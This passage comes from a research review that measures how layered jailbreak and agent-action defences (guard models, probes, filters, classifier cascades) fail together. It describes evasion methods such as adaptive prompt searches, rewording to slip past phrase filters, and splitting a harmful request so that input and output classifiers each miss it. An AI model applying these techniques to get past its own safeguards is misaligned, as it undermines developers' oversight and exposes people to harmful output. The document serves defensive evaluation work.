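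A collection of risky shell commands from another team gave a less favourable result, and every gate missed most of the commands. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, and the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49. Pairing a judge with the rule layer was still better than pairing it with a second judge, but the rule layer's failures were clearly correlated with the judges'.

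The pattern held when Yang reran the Claude judges with different versions, although Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95 on the lenient count. On the strict count, pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.2.

Layers with different weaknesses can also raise different false alarms. The rule layer wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17. Adding the rule layer to any of these judges would therefore produce at least 16 more false alarms than the judge alone.

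### Defences that act through the same model

Jailbreak defences are harder to test this way because many of them don't make a separate decision. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 defences and combinations on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. All of them change the target model or its input. Long and colleagues asked the model whether it would refuse each query and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing.

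The defences mostly worked in one of two ways. Safety reminders and extra safety training made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless queries. Rewriting the query, for example by describing the image in words or analysing the user's intention, helped the model distinguish between them. Adding random noise to the input did very little.

On the MOSSBench test set, the larger model stopped 30% of harmful queries and answered 96% of harmless ones without a defence. When shown examples of refusals, it stopped 52% of harmful queries and answered 92% of harmless ones. Safety training raised the smaller model's rate of stopping harmful queries from 14% to 50%, but lowered its rate of answering harmless ones from 97% to 88%. On the other test set, MM-SafetyBench, no single defence stopped more than 25% of harmful queries on either model.

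Combining two defences that make the model more cautious stopped more harmful queries but also made the model less helpful. Combining one of them with query rewriting gave a better balance, making the model more likely to refuse harmful queries and about as likely, or even less likely, to refuse harmless ones.

Long and colleagues didn't measure how often two defences failed on the same query, and that measurement would hardly make sense for two reminders. Both reminders raise the same probability in the same model, so together they are more like one stronger layer than two, and they don't have separate miss rates to multiply.

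### Layers for different threats

A stack can also provide fewer layers of protection against a given threat than it appears to, because its layers deal with different problems. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small simulated applications and sent them 17 test attacks. The attacks covered five items from a well-known list of security risks for language-model applications, including jailbreaks, leaks of the developer's hidden instructions, and excessive use of computing resources.

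One application had no defences. A second had only a filter that looked for phrases typical of known attacks, and a third had only usage limits, such as a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had both, along with a login for its tools and a filter that removed passwords and personal data.

The phrase filter stopped all the jailbreaks and leaks of hidden instructions, but none of the other attacks. Only the full stack prevented unauthorised use of the tools. The usage limits also stopped every jailbreak, because the testing program sent its requests so quickly that it hit the rate limit before it got to the jailbreaks.

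Maiorano then slowed the requests down and used a larger set of 60 prompts. The usage limits now blocked none of them, and the full stack blocked exactly the same share as the phrase filter alone. Against a patient attacker, only the phrase filter could block jailbreak prompts, so the other layers did not multiply its protection.

That one layer also blocked fewer attacks when they were reworded. After Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model reworded each prompt five times, the filter's block rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to zero for attempts to extract hidden instructions, though there were only eight original prompts of the latter kind.

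In a further test, Maiorano put a real Gemini model behind the filter, got identical block rates, and concluded that the model's safety training had added nothing measurable. This conclusion is doubtful because the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply was an error code or contained the filter's stock refusal. If Gemini had refused in different words, the test would have counted the attack as a success.

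### Combinations of jailbreak defences

The broadest test of combinations is *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. Luo and Han first ran the attacks on undefended models and picked five effective ones. They then tested these five against single defences and combinations on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each attack was allowed between 5 and 80 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, and it succeeded on a request if any try worked.

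Two guard models that check the prompt, Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced the attack success rate by 82% on average. Two that check the answer, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, reduced it by 84%. All four together reduced it by 95%. Multiplying the shares that remained after each pair, 18% and 16%, predicts that 3% of the original success rate would remain, but 5% did.

However, that comparison isn't very reliable. The prompt guards alone stopped every attempt by two of the attacks, but the same attacks succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests when answer guards were added. An extra check on the answer can't let through a prompt that an earlier guard has blocked, so there must be some error or inconsistency between the runs.

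Adding more guards to review the model's answers helped little against SequentialBreak, an attack that embeds the harmful request in a longer series of tasks. The attack succeeded on 65% of requests when WildGuard alone reviewed Vicuna's answers, and on 53% when four guard models did. It succeeded on 9% when WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 both checked the prompt.

Some defences that looked useless on their own helped in combination. ReNeLLM, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 91% of requests against undefended Vicuna and 94% when Prompt Guard 2 was the only defence. But adding Prompt Guard 2 to WildGuard cut the success rate from 60% to 43%. Adding a likelihood filter, which had also failed to help on its own, reduced it to 30%.

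The number of tries probably explains this. A filter that blocks half of all attempts hardly matters to an attacker with dozens of prompts that would work, but it matters a lot if another layer has left only one or two. This reason differs from the one in Yang's study but leads to the same advice, to judge a layer by what it adds to the stack.

Luo and Han also tested their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new requests. The two larger combinations cut attack success by 92% to 100%, but wrongly refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, many of which were chosen to sound risky. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard alone cut attack success by 85% to 90% and refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of the harmless prompts.

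### Which pairs looked independent

Luo and Han don't calculate failure correlations, but their detailed results allow a rough check. The table compares three of their pairs with two of Yang's. The jailbreak attacks all targeted GPT-3.5, and their miss rates are the success rate with guards divided by the success rate without any guard.

| Pair | Test | Joint failure rate if independent | Observed |
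|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus as judges | Agent actions | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | Agent actions | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, checking answers | Attack that discourages refusals | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, checking prompts | SequentialBreak | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, checking prompts | SequentialBreak | 9.5% | 14.4% |

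Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both judge whether an answer's content is harmful. They missed the same harmful answers about 23 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The exact ratio is unreliable because it is based on a handful of successful attacks, and another AI judge decided which answers were harmful. That judge matched human labels on 90% of the answers from defended models. If it wrongly labels a harmless answer harmful, both guards will appear to have failed together when they correctly let it through.

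The two nearly independent pairs each combine a layer that checks the form of the input with one that checks its meaning. The rule layer searches for particular strings, while Opus evaluates what the action would do. Prompt Guard 2 checks for signs of a jailbreak technique, and WildGuard checks for harmful content.

This difference doesn't guarantee independence. Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard differ in much the same way, and they missed one and a half times the predicted share. In the SequentialBreak figures, the attacker also has three versions of each prompt. This makes both pairs look more independent than they are, because one version might get past the first guard and another past the second, while none gets past both.

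A layer that responds to form is also likely to be the easier one to evade, as Maiorano's reworded prompts showed for the phrase filter. If an attacker learned to write dangerous actions that matched none of the rules in Yang's study, and Opus missed these at its usual rate, the rules and Opus together would miss 10.5% of dangerous actions instead of 1.3%, the same as Opus alone.

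## A seven-layer stack measured against adaptive attackers

Unlike the experiments described so far, Alotaibi and Ahmed's used automated attackers that adapted their test cases to the defences. They tested seven defences one at a time, then several of them together. Yang, who did not test the gates in his own study against an adaptive attacker, calls this the closest earlier measurement of correlated failure in a stack of defences.

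Alotaibi and Ahmed published the study in August 2026 and revised it heavily in November. One of the main results reversed after they ran each main attack three times instead of once and set the filters' thresholds on different data.

### Seven defences, two models and two attackers

| Defence | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Perception | Blocks prompts with very improbable wording |
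| Token-anomaly filter | Perception | Blocks prompts with unusual-looking tokens |
| Middle-layer probe | Perception | Reads activations about halfway through the target model |
| Early-layer probe | Perception | Reads activations nearer the start of the target model |
| Guard model (Llama Guard 3) | Perception and generation | Classifies both the prompt and the answer |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Generation | Adds text that makes the target model more inclined to refuse |
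| Altered-copy check (SmoothLLM) | Perception | Runs the target model on randomly changed copies of the prompt and follows the majority |

Two of these assignments are debatable. The probes read the target model's internal state, but they can block a prompt before the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt changes the input but is meant to steer the opening of the answer, and in August the researchers described it as a stand-in for SafeDecoding.

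None of the seven defences belongs to the parameter layer, which varies only with the choice of target model. The targets are Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2, whose safety training is strong. Both are open models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The attackers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that also contains 100 harmless requests on matching subjects. With three repeats, each defence faced 300 attempts. One attacker was a search program that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the other was a language model that tried 24. Both adapted their prompts to the defence in place.

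An AI grader that took no part in the attacks then judged five times whether each answer was harmful, and the majority decided. The grader refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers, so a second grader from another developer judged those and found 167 harmful. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences.

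One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automated graders' verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful. The graders had judged 402 harmful. The true attack success rates are therefore probably higher than reported, by up to 6 percentage points for a given defence.

### Three kinds of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who discuss correlated layers tend to run together three different quantities.

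One question is whether an attacker can get the same requests past each defence. Suppose an attacker gets instructions for making a nerve agent past the likelihood filter with one prompt and past a probe with another. Both defences have failed on the same request, but there may be no single prompt that beats both.

Another question is whether two defences miss the same prompt. The formula for φ describes this, because it requires both layers to receive the same input.

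The last quantity is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. The attacker needs one prompt that gets past every layer and still produces a harmful answer, and each layer can change what the others receive. Developers care most about this quantity, and the other two don't determine it.

### What each defence achieved alone

The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column is the share of the 100 matched harmless requests that got no answer.

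| Defence | Success rate, search program | Success rate, language model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Altered-copy check | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

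Against the search program, the guard model was the only defence that helped much. The altered-copy check helped a little, and the results for the other five were within the margin of error of having no defence.

Some of those five do well against an attacker who doesn't adapt. As in Xu and colleagues' tests, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt with gibberish attached, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the search program. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 adapted prompts.

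The language model got past the guard model far more often than the search program did, with about a thirtieth of the effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model flagged the search program's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the language model reworded requests until they looked harmless.

They add that the guard model is still useful, because 81% of the language model's attempts failed against it. But 78% failed with no defence, so the guard model cut this attacker's success rate only from 22% to 19%. The true effect may be larger, because attacks on a defence started from prompts found in the undefended run and so involved more total effort. The refusal-priming prompt, which had no effect against the search program, cut the language model's success rate to 7%.

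A real attacker could use both methods. Without a defence, at least one method succeeded in 228 of the 300 attempts, or 76%. With the guard model, at least one succeeded in 64, or 21%. With the refusal-priming prompt, the figure was again 76%. The guard model is still by far the best single layer, but 21% is about seven times the 3% found with the search program alone.

The results for pairs and stacks that follow are for the search program and Vicuna, except where another attacker or target model is named.

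### Correlation without any defences

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each defence separately and compared which requests got through. The 15 pairs of defences that didn't include the guard model had failure correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that the defences share weaknesses.

They then treated each of the three attack runs on undefended Vicuna as if it were a defence, and found an average correlation of 0.62 between the runs. Ten of the 15 pairs of real defences had lower correlations. The other five were higher by at most 0.03, but the three correlations between undefended runs differed by up to 0.09, so no pair of defences could be distinguished from two attacks on an undefended model.

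Most of the correlation arises because some requests are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved the same effect for separately written programs. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded without a defence. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation. In a statistical model of the same data, the share was 83%.

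The result doesn't show that the defences fail independently. Suppose an attacker can get 74% of requests past each of two defences. If the defences failed independently, 55% of requests would get past both, but with a correlation of φ = 0.62 between their failures, 67% do. An estimate of joint failure has to include this excess whether it comes from differences in how difficult the requests are or from a flaw the defences share.

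The same correlation appears when there are no defences, so it doesn't show that the defences share a mechanism either. The two probes were the most likely pair to share one, because they read the same network and learned from the same examples. Their correlation was the highest, at 0.65, but that was barely above the figure for no defence.

The match also has a simpler explanation. Five of the six defences in these pairs hardly affected the search program, so attacking them was nearly the same as attacking the bare model again. An experiment can reveal shared weaknesses only if the defences stop a fair number of attacks.

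Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. This isn't good evidence of independence either, because the search program got past the guard model only about nine times in 300, too few to estimate these correlations reliably.

The language model attacker led to the same conclusion. Its undefended runs had an average correlation of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs had a higher correlation, by 0.03. The August version had only one run of each attack, so the researchers had no such baseline and compared the correlations with zero. They found all 15 significantly positive and concluded that independence had failed. Independence does still fail, but the correlations are much less informative about the defences than they seemed.

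### Running every defence on the same prompts

To test whether defences miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from one run of all eight attacks, seven against defences and one against the bare model. They then ran each defence on all 800 prompts.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a failure correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Vicuna gave the same answers with either defence as with none, so each also had a correlation of 1 with no defence. It would be surprising if the two defences had identical weaknesses, since one measures how predictable the wording is and the other reads the model's activations.

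The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so they too were almost inactive. The guard model blocked 786. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation between the two defences was within 0.04 of the correlation between the more active defence and the undefended model. Measuring these pairs added almost nothing to comparing each defence with the undefended model.

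Prompts tuned to one defence worked nearly as well against the others. Excluding the guard model, a defence let through 72% of the prompts tuned against it and 70% of the rest. Tuning made little difference because most of the defences posed no distinct obstacle for the attacker to adapt to.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its correlation with no defence was 0.965. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked, and its correlation with no defence was 0.52. A developer who compared only the number of blocked prompts would choose the probe, even though the filter is the better defence.

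### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six combinations as complete systems. They compared each result with a prediction: the share of requests on which the search program had beaten every defence in the combination individually.

| Stack | Success rate when assembled | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven defences | 2% | 2% | 3% |
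| Six defences, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal priming | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and altered-copy check | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs of defences did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack did somewhat better than its best member, the altered-copy check. The attacker succeeded 7 times in 300 against all seven defences and 9 times against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

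In the five stacks without the guard model, the attacker did 7 to 10 percentage points better than predicted. None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions between the layers, which don't show up when each layer is tested separately.

The prediction method probably explains much of the gap. It counts a request as reachable only if the attacker succeeded in every separate run, so one chance failure counts as protection. If two undefended runs each succeed on 74% of requests and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. The method would predict that two layers that do nothing reduce the success rate by 7 points, which is about the size of the gap for the pairs. Requiring success in six runs would lower the prediction further.

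So the gaps are good evidence against estimating a stack's protection from attacks on each layer separately, though only weak evidence that the layers undermined one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing each defence separately to find out which ones have any effect, and then attacking the assembled stack. Yang recommends much the same procedure for action gates.

Only the six-layer result reversed between August and November. In August, the separate attacks predicted a success rate of 19%, but the attack on the assembled six layers found no working prompt for any of the 100 requests. That result was the basis for their earlier point that very few prompts may satisfy every layer at once. In November, an attacker succeeded on 57% of requests against a stack of the same six kinds of defence.

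The new thresholds explain part of this. The search program got past the token-anomaly filter on only 35% of requests with the August threshold, but the filter made no difference with the November threshold, which the researchers set on an outside collection of ordinary instructions. In the revised experiment, each search against a defence also started from prompts that already worked without that defence. This gave the attacker a better chance, since an automated search may miss prompts that would get past the defence.

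### Counting the target model's resistance once

The six-layer result can also be compared with the multiplication claim, but the obvious calculation is wrong. Multiplying the six defences' success rates gives:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

The measured attack success rate of 0.57 is four times the 0.14 predicted by multiplying the six layers' rates, but this comparison overstates how badly multiplication failed. Vicuna resists 26% of the attacks with no defence, and all six rates include that resistance. If the six layers did nothing, attacks would succeed against each at a rate of 0.74, and multiplying those rates would give 0.16. Nearly all the protection in the 0.14 figure therefore comes from counting Vicuna's own resistance six times.

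A fair calculation counts it once, starting from the undefended rate of 0.74 and multiplying by each defence's relative effect. The altered-copy check lowers the rate from 0.74 to 0.65, so its factor is 0.65/0.74, or 0.88. The other five factors are between 0.97 and 1.01. Applying all six gives about 0.64.

The stack therefore did slightly better than multiplication predicts. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the measured rate runs from 51% to 62% and each of the six rates is uncertain by about 5 points either way. For the four pairs, in table order, the same calculation gives 72%, 74%, 74% and 65%, and the measured rates were 72%, 75%, 76% and 66%.

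This agreement is not good evidence that the layers are independent, because a layer that stops almost no attacks adds almost no protection whether or not its failures are independent. The six-layer stack let most attacks through mainly because five of its layers barely worked against this attacker, and correlation between failures contributed little.

A developer who already has the altered-copy check and is considering the other five defences should compare 57% with 65%. The 47% figure is relevant to deciding whether separate attacks can replace an attack on the assembled stack, and the 64% figure is relevant to testing whether protection multiplies. The 14% figure isn't useful for any of these purposes.

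### The cost in harmless requests

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 matched harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each defence separately, only 60 of the 100 were refused by at least one. The stack refused all 60, plus 23 that every defence had allowed on its own.

They repeated the test with 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusals. The refusal rate predicted from the separate runs was 90%, but the stack refused 398 of the 400, or 99.5%.

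The evidence for interactions is much stronger here than in the attack results. Nobody searched for these prompts, so an unlucky search can't explain the gap, and the figures for the matched requests were the same in all three repeats. The likely cause is that two of the defences change the target model's input. The refusal-priming prompt makes Vicuna more likely to refuse, and the altered-copy check scrambles some of the characters. Vicuna may answer a harmless request after either change alone but refuse it after both.

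The assembled stack refused 83% of the matched requests. This was considerably worse than the roughly 68% expected from independent layers, even though the seven defences, when tested separately, tended to refuse the same requests. The estimate again has to allow for the target model's own refusals. Vicuna refuses 8% of the matched requests by itself, and combining the defences' separate rates without correcting for this counts those refusals seven times and gives 81%.

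The guard model alone let through 3% of the search program's attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless requests. Adding the other six defences stopped two more attacks in 300 but raised false refusals to 83%, a trade few developers would accept. Without the guard model, the other six defences refused 82% of the harmless requests, and the attacker still succeeded on 57% of the harmful ones.

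Stacks don't have to disrupt normal use this much. Luo and Han chose defences partly for how little they harmed ordinary answers, and kept false refusals to 8% or less. However, they tested only attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, so a stack with similarly few false refusals might not stop an adaptive attacker.

Layers can interfere with one another in cruder ways. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences that protect an AI agent's stored memories from tampering. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, the component that ranks the memories lost access to them and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the main experiment. They point out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

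Interactions between defences could also be useful. Luo and Han note that combining the best defences from each stage may miss a better stack, since one defence can affect another. For example, a defence that rewrites the prompt can change the input to a later guard model. Finding these better stacks would require testing far more combinations.

### A target model that refuses more

Llama-2 resists attacks much better than Vicuna. The search program succeeded on 15% of requests without a defence, on 1.3% with the guard model, and in none of 300 attempts against the full stack.

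That zero is less impressive than it looks, because even without added defences Llama-2 refused half of the matched harmless requests and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts, and with the full stack it refused all 500.

Without the guard model, the attacker succeeded on 6.3% of requests. The rate predicted from attacks on each layer separately was 1.3%. The best single layer, the refusal-priming prompt, let through 5.3% on its own, so there was no sign that the additional layers helped, as with Vicuna's pairs.

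On Llama-2, the search program succeeded on 50% of requests with the altered-copy check in place and 15% with no defence, but the check itself may not have helped the attacker. To explain the gap, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the prompts from one run against the check and tried them on the bare model, where 42% worked. With the check in place, 53% of the same prompts worked, a difference that could be chance.

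So most of the increase came from better prompts. The search against the check found prompts that also worked on the bare model, and the undefended rate of 15% understated how vulnerable Llama-2 was. The fair version of the multiplication calculation therefore won't work for Llama-2, because it needs a reliable undefended rate.

On Vicuna, the check clearly helped when both versions received the same prompts. Prompts from the undefended run succeeded 76% of the time without the check and 54% with it. The separate attacks showed a smaller effect because the attacker had adapted to the check. The same defence can therefore look harmful, useless or fairly good, depending on the target model and which prompts the researchers use.

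### Limits of the experiment

Both target models date from 2023, and Vicuna, which produced the most informative results, is unusually easy to jailbreak. When Luo and Han sent undisguised harmful requests up to 80 times each, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 98% of them, compared with 11% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama-2 also scored 9%, so in this respect it is closer to later commercial models than Vicuna is.

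Each attack was a single text prompt, so the results may not hold for requests spread over several messages or hidden in images. Each automated attacker also used only one strategy, whereas a person could switch between several. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers in only one order, and the same defences might behave differently in another.

The stack also contained only one strong defence. Adding weak layers to it, or to each other, achieved little against the search program, but the experiment can't show whether two strong layers fail together. That question matters more to a developer choosing between a second guard model and a good probe.

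Testing two strong layers is difficult because the method requires failures to analyse. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the three correlations between undefended runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two repeats, no pair of defences exceeded the baseline, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. After the third repeat lowered the baseline, eight pairs exceeded it. Luo and Han had the same problem with the strongest commercial models. Almost no attacks succeeded in pilot runs, so they used weaker models for most of their experiments.

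As calculated earlier, two layers that each miss 1% of attacks jointly miss 0.01% if they are independent and 0.41% if φ is 0.4. In a test with 100 attacks, the expected number of joint failures is 0.01 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the most likely result is none either way. With 2,000 attacks, the expected numbers are 0.2 and about 8, which a tester could tell apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that finding a method that stays informative when defences are effective is an open problem.

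## What tests of deployed systems show

Developers can learn something about a strong stack without waiting for thousands of joint failures. They can ask outsiders to attack the assembled system, often for money, and report the hours, attempts and successes. These tests involve every layer at once and attackers who adapt, so they are the best available evidence of how well a whole stack protects. However, they seldom show which layers missed the same attack.

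Attacks that aren't adapted to a defence would be a poor test of it. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacks not designed for their open three-part pipeline succeeded on 0% of a set of severely harmful requests, while one designed for it succeeded on 71%.

### Two classifiers that each saw half the exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example from a commercial developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which an input classifier read only the prompt and an output classifier read only the answer, as the target model wrote it. Both learned from examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written account of what to allow and what to block. The input classifier could also catch attempts to get round the output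 classifier, which is close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further tests of the original system. It had added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and it had two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the target model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

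An attacker could do both in one exchange. The attack exploited the designers' decision to divide the conversation between the layers, so each classifier had only half of the evidence, which was not enough on its own. This is an unusually clear case of joint failure in a production design, and it can be explained without shared training data or a shared definition of harm.

Such disguises also make the target model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions. It answered 74% correctly normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. So an attacker who gets past every layer may still get bad instructions. But the loss of capability depends heavily on the attack, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce it.

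### One classifier in place of two

Anthropic solved this by replacing the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked but used 50% more compute than the pair, so the next version was a cascade. A small model screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones to a larger model, which decided whether to block them. In the final version, a hidden-state probe does the screening. For exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier.

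Outside testers attacked all four systems for top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries |
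|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to develop, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Against the original pair, testers had found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours of work.

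The final system needs about a thirtieth of the computation of the original pair, and it flagged only 1 in 2,000 real requests during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate is even lower. Strong protection evidently doesn't require nearly as many false refusals as the seven-layer experiment produced, although that experiment used harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones.

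There is weaker evidence that each system is more robust than the original pair. If the final system were as easy to break as the original, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 15% of the time. For the single exchange classifier, the figure is about 25%. Anthropic also changed the reward scheme, half of the questions and the guarded model between tests. The results are good evidence that the new system is far cheaper to run and no worse, but they only weakly suggest that it is harder to break.

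Finding no universal jailbreaks is also limited evidence of safety. If testers found one every 580 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Total hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, because some testers are much better than others. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

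### Why a cascade isn't a stack

In the Swiss cheese model, any layer can stop an attack. In a cascade, the larger classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack the probe misses gets through however good the classifier is. If the probe failed to flag 1% of attacks and the classifier missed 2% of the rest, the cascade would miss about 3% of attacks, which is roughly the sum of the two miss rates rather than their product, 0.02%.

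Anthropic compensates for this by giving the probe a low threshold for flagging exchanges. The probe passes about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, which blocks roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. This is a sensible way to save computation, but multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates, as someone might who knew only that the system has two, would be a worse mistake than assuming independence.

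Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. If a bug stops the system from consulting the probe or the classifier, the differences between their weaknesses give no protection. Testing each layer separately would miss this common cause of failure, which is one more reason to attack the system as deployed.

### Does a probe catch what a classifier misses?

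Cunningham and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this from a commercial developer. They scored about 7,000 exchanges with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and with two separate classifiers of different sizes. The exchanges came from testers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than the two classifiers did.

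Combining the scores showed the same pattern. The probe and the larger classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, whereas combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. The probe added more even though all three were trained on the same kind of data and another Anthropic classifier supplied the probe's training labels. This is probably because the probe reads the target model's activations, while the classifiers read text.

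This supports pairing a probe with a classifier, but it doesn't give φ. A rank correlation takes in all the exchanges, including the many that every layer catches easily, and joint failure depends on the few that score low on both. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for combining scores on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which flatters the combination a little. (Equal weights did almost as well.)

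The exchanges were also a fixed collection, so nobody had tried to fool this probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests blocked none of the adapted ones. Anthropic's probe is much more sophisticated, since it reads every layer of the target model throughout the answer. The complete system held up well against people who adapted their attacks, but that result covers the probe and the classifier together.

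Even partial independence would be worth having, because a probe adds so little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. Their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, but this matters less when the probe only decides what to pass on for further checking.

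### How long the UK government's testers needed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with AI developers to test their safeguards by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It defines a universal jailbreak as any attack that works across a range of malicious requests, which is a looser definition than Anthropic's.

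The effort needed to jailbreak a system had risen sharply, though. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

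It notes that this progress came after several companies added more layers, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. But the total time needed to beat the defences doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Protection could have multiplied 40-fold if the developer added an independent layer that stopped 39 of every 40 attempts. The same increase could have occurred if the old layers still took 10 minutes to beat and a new one took the other seven hours.

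The two systems also represent the best case. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of malicious request. Some monitoring models cover only one kind of harm, so the same product can have several layers of defence against questions about pathogens but fewer against other harmful questions. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

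General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition, so a more capable model is not necessarily better protected. A more capable target model can even create a hole in the defences, because the attacker and the model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker guard model doesn't understand. A developer who upgrades the target model but not the guard model may therefore make the whole system less secure.

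Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download undermines nearly all of its defences at once. Users can switch off the monitoring models and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

### Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra

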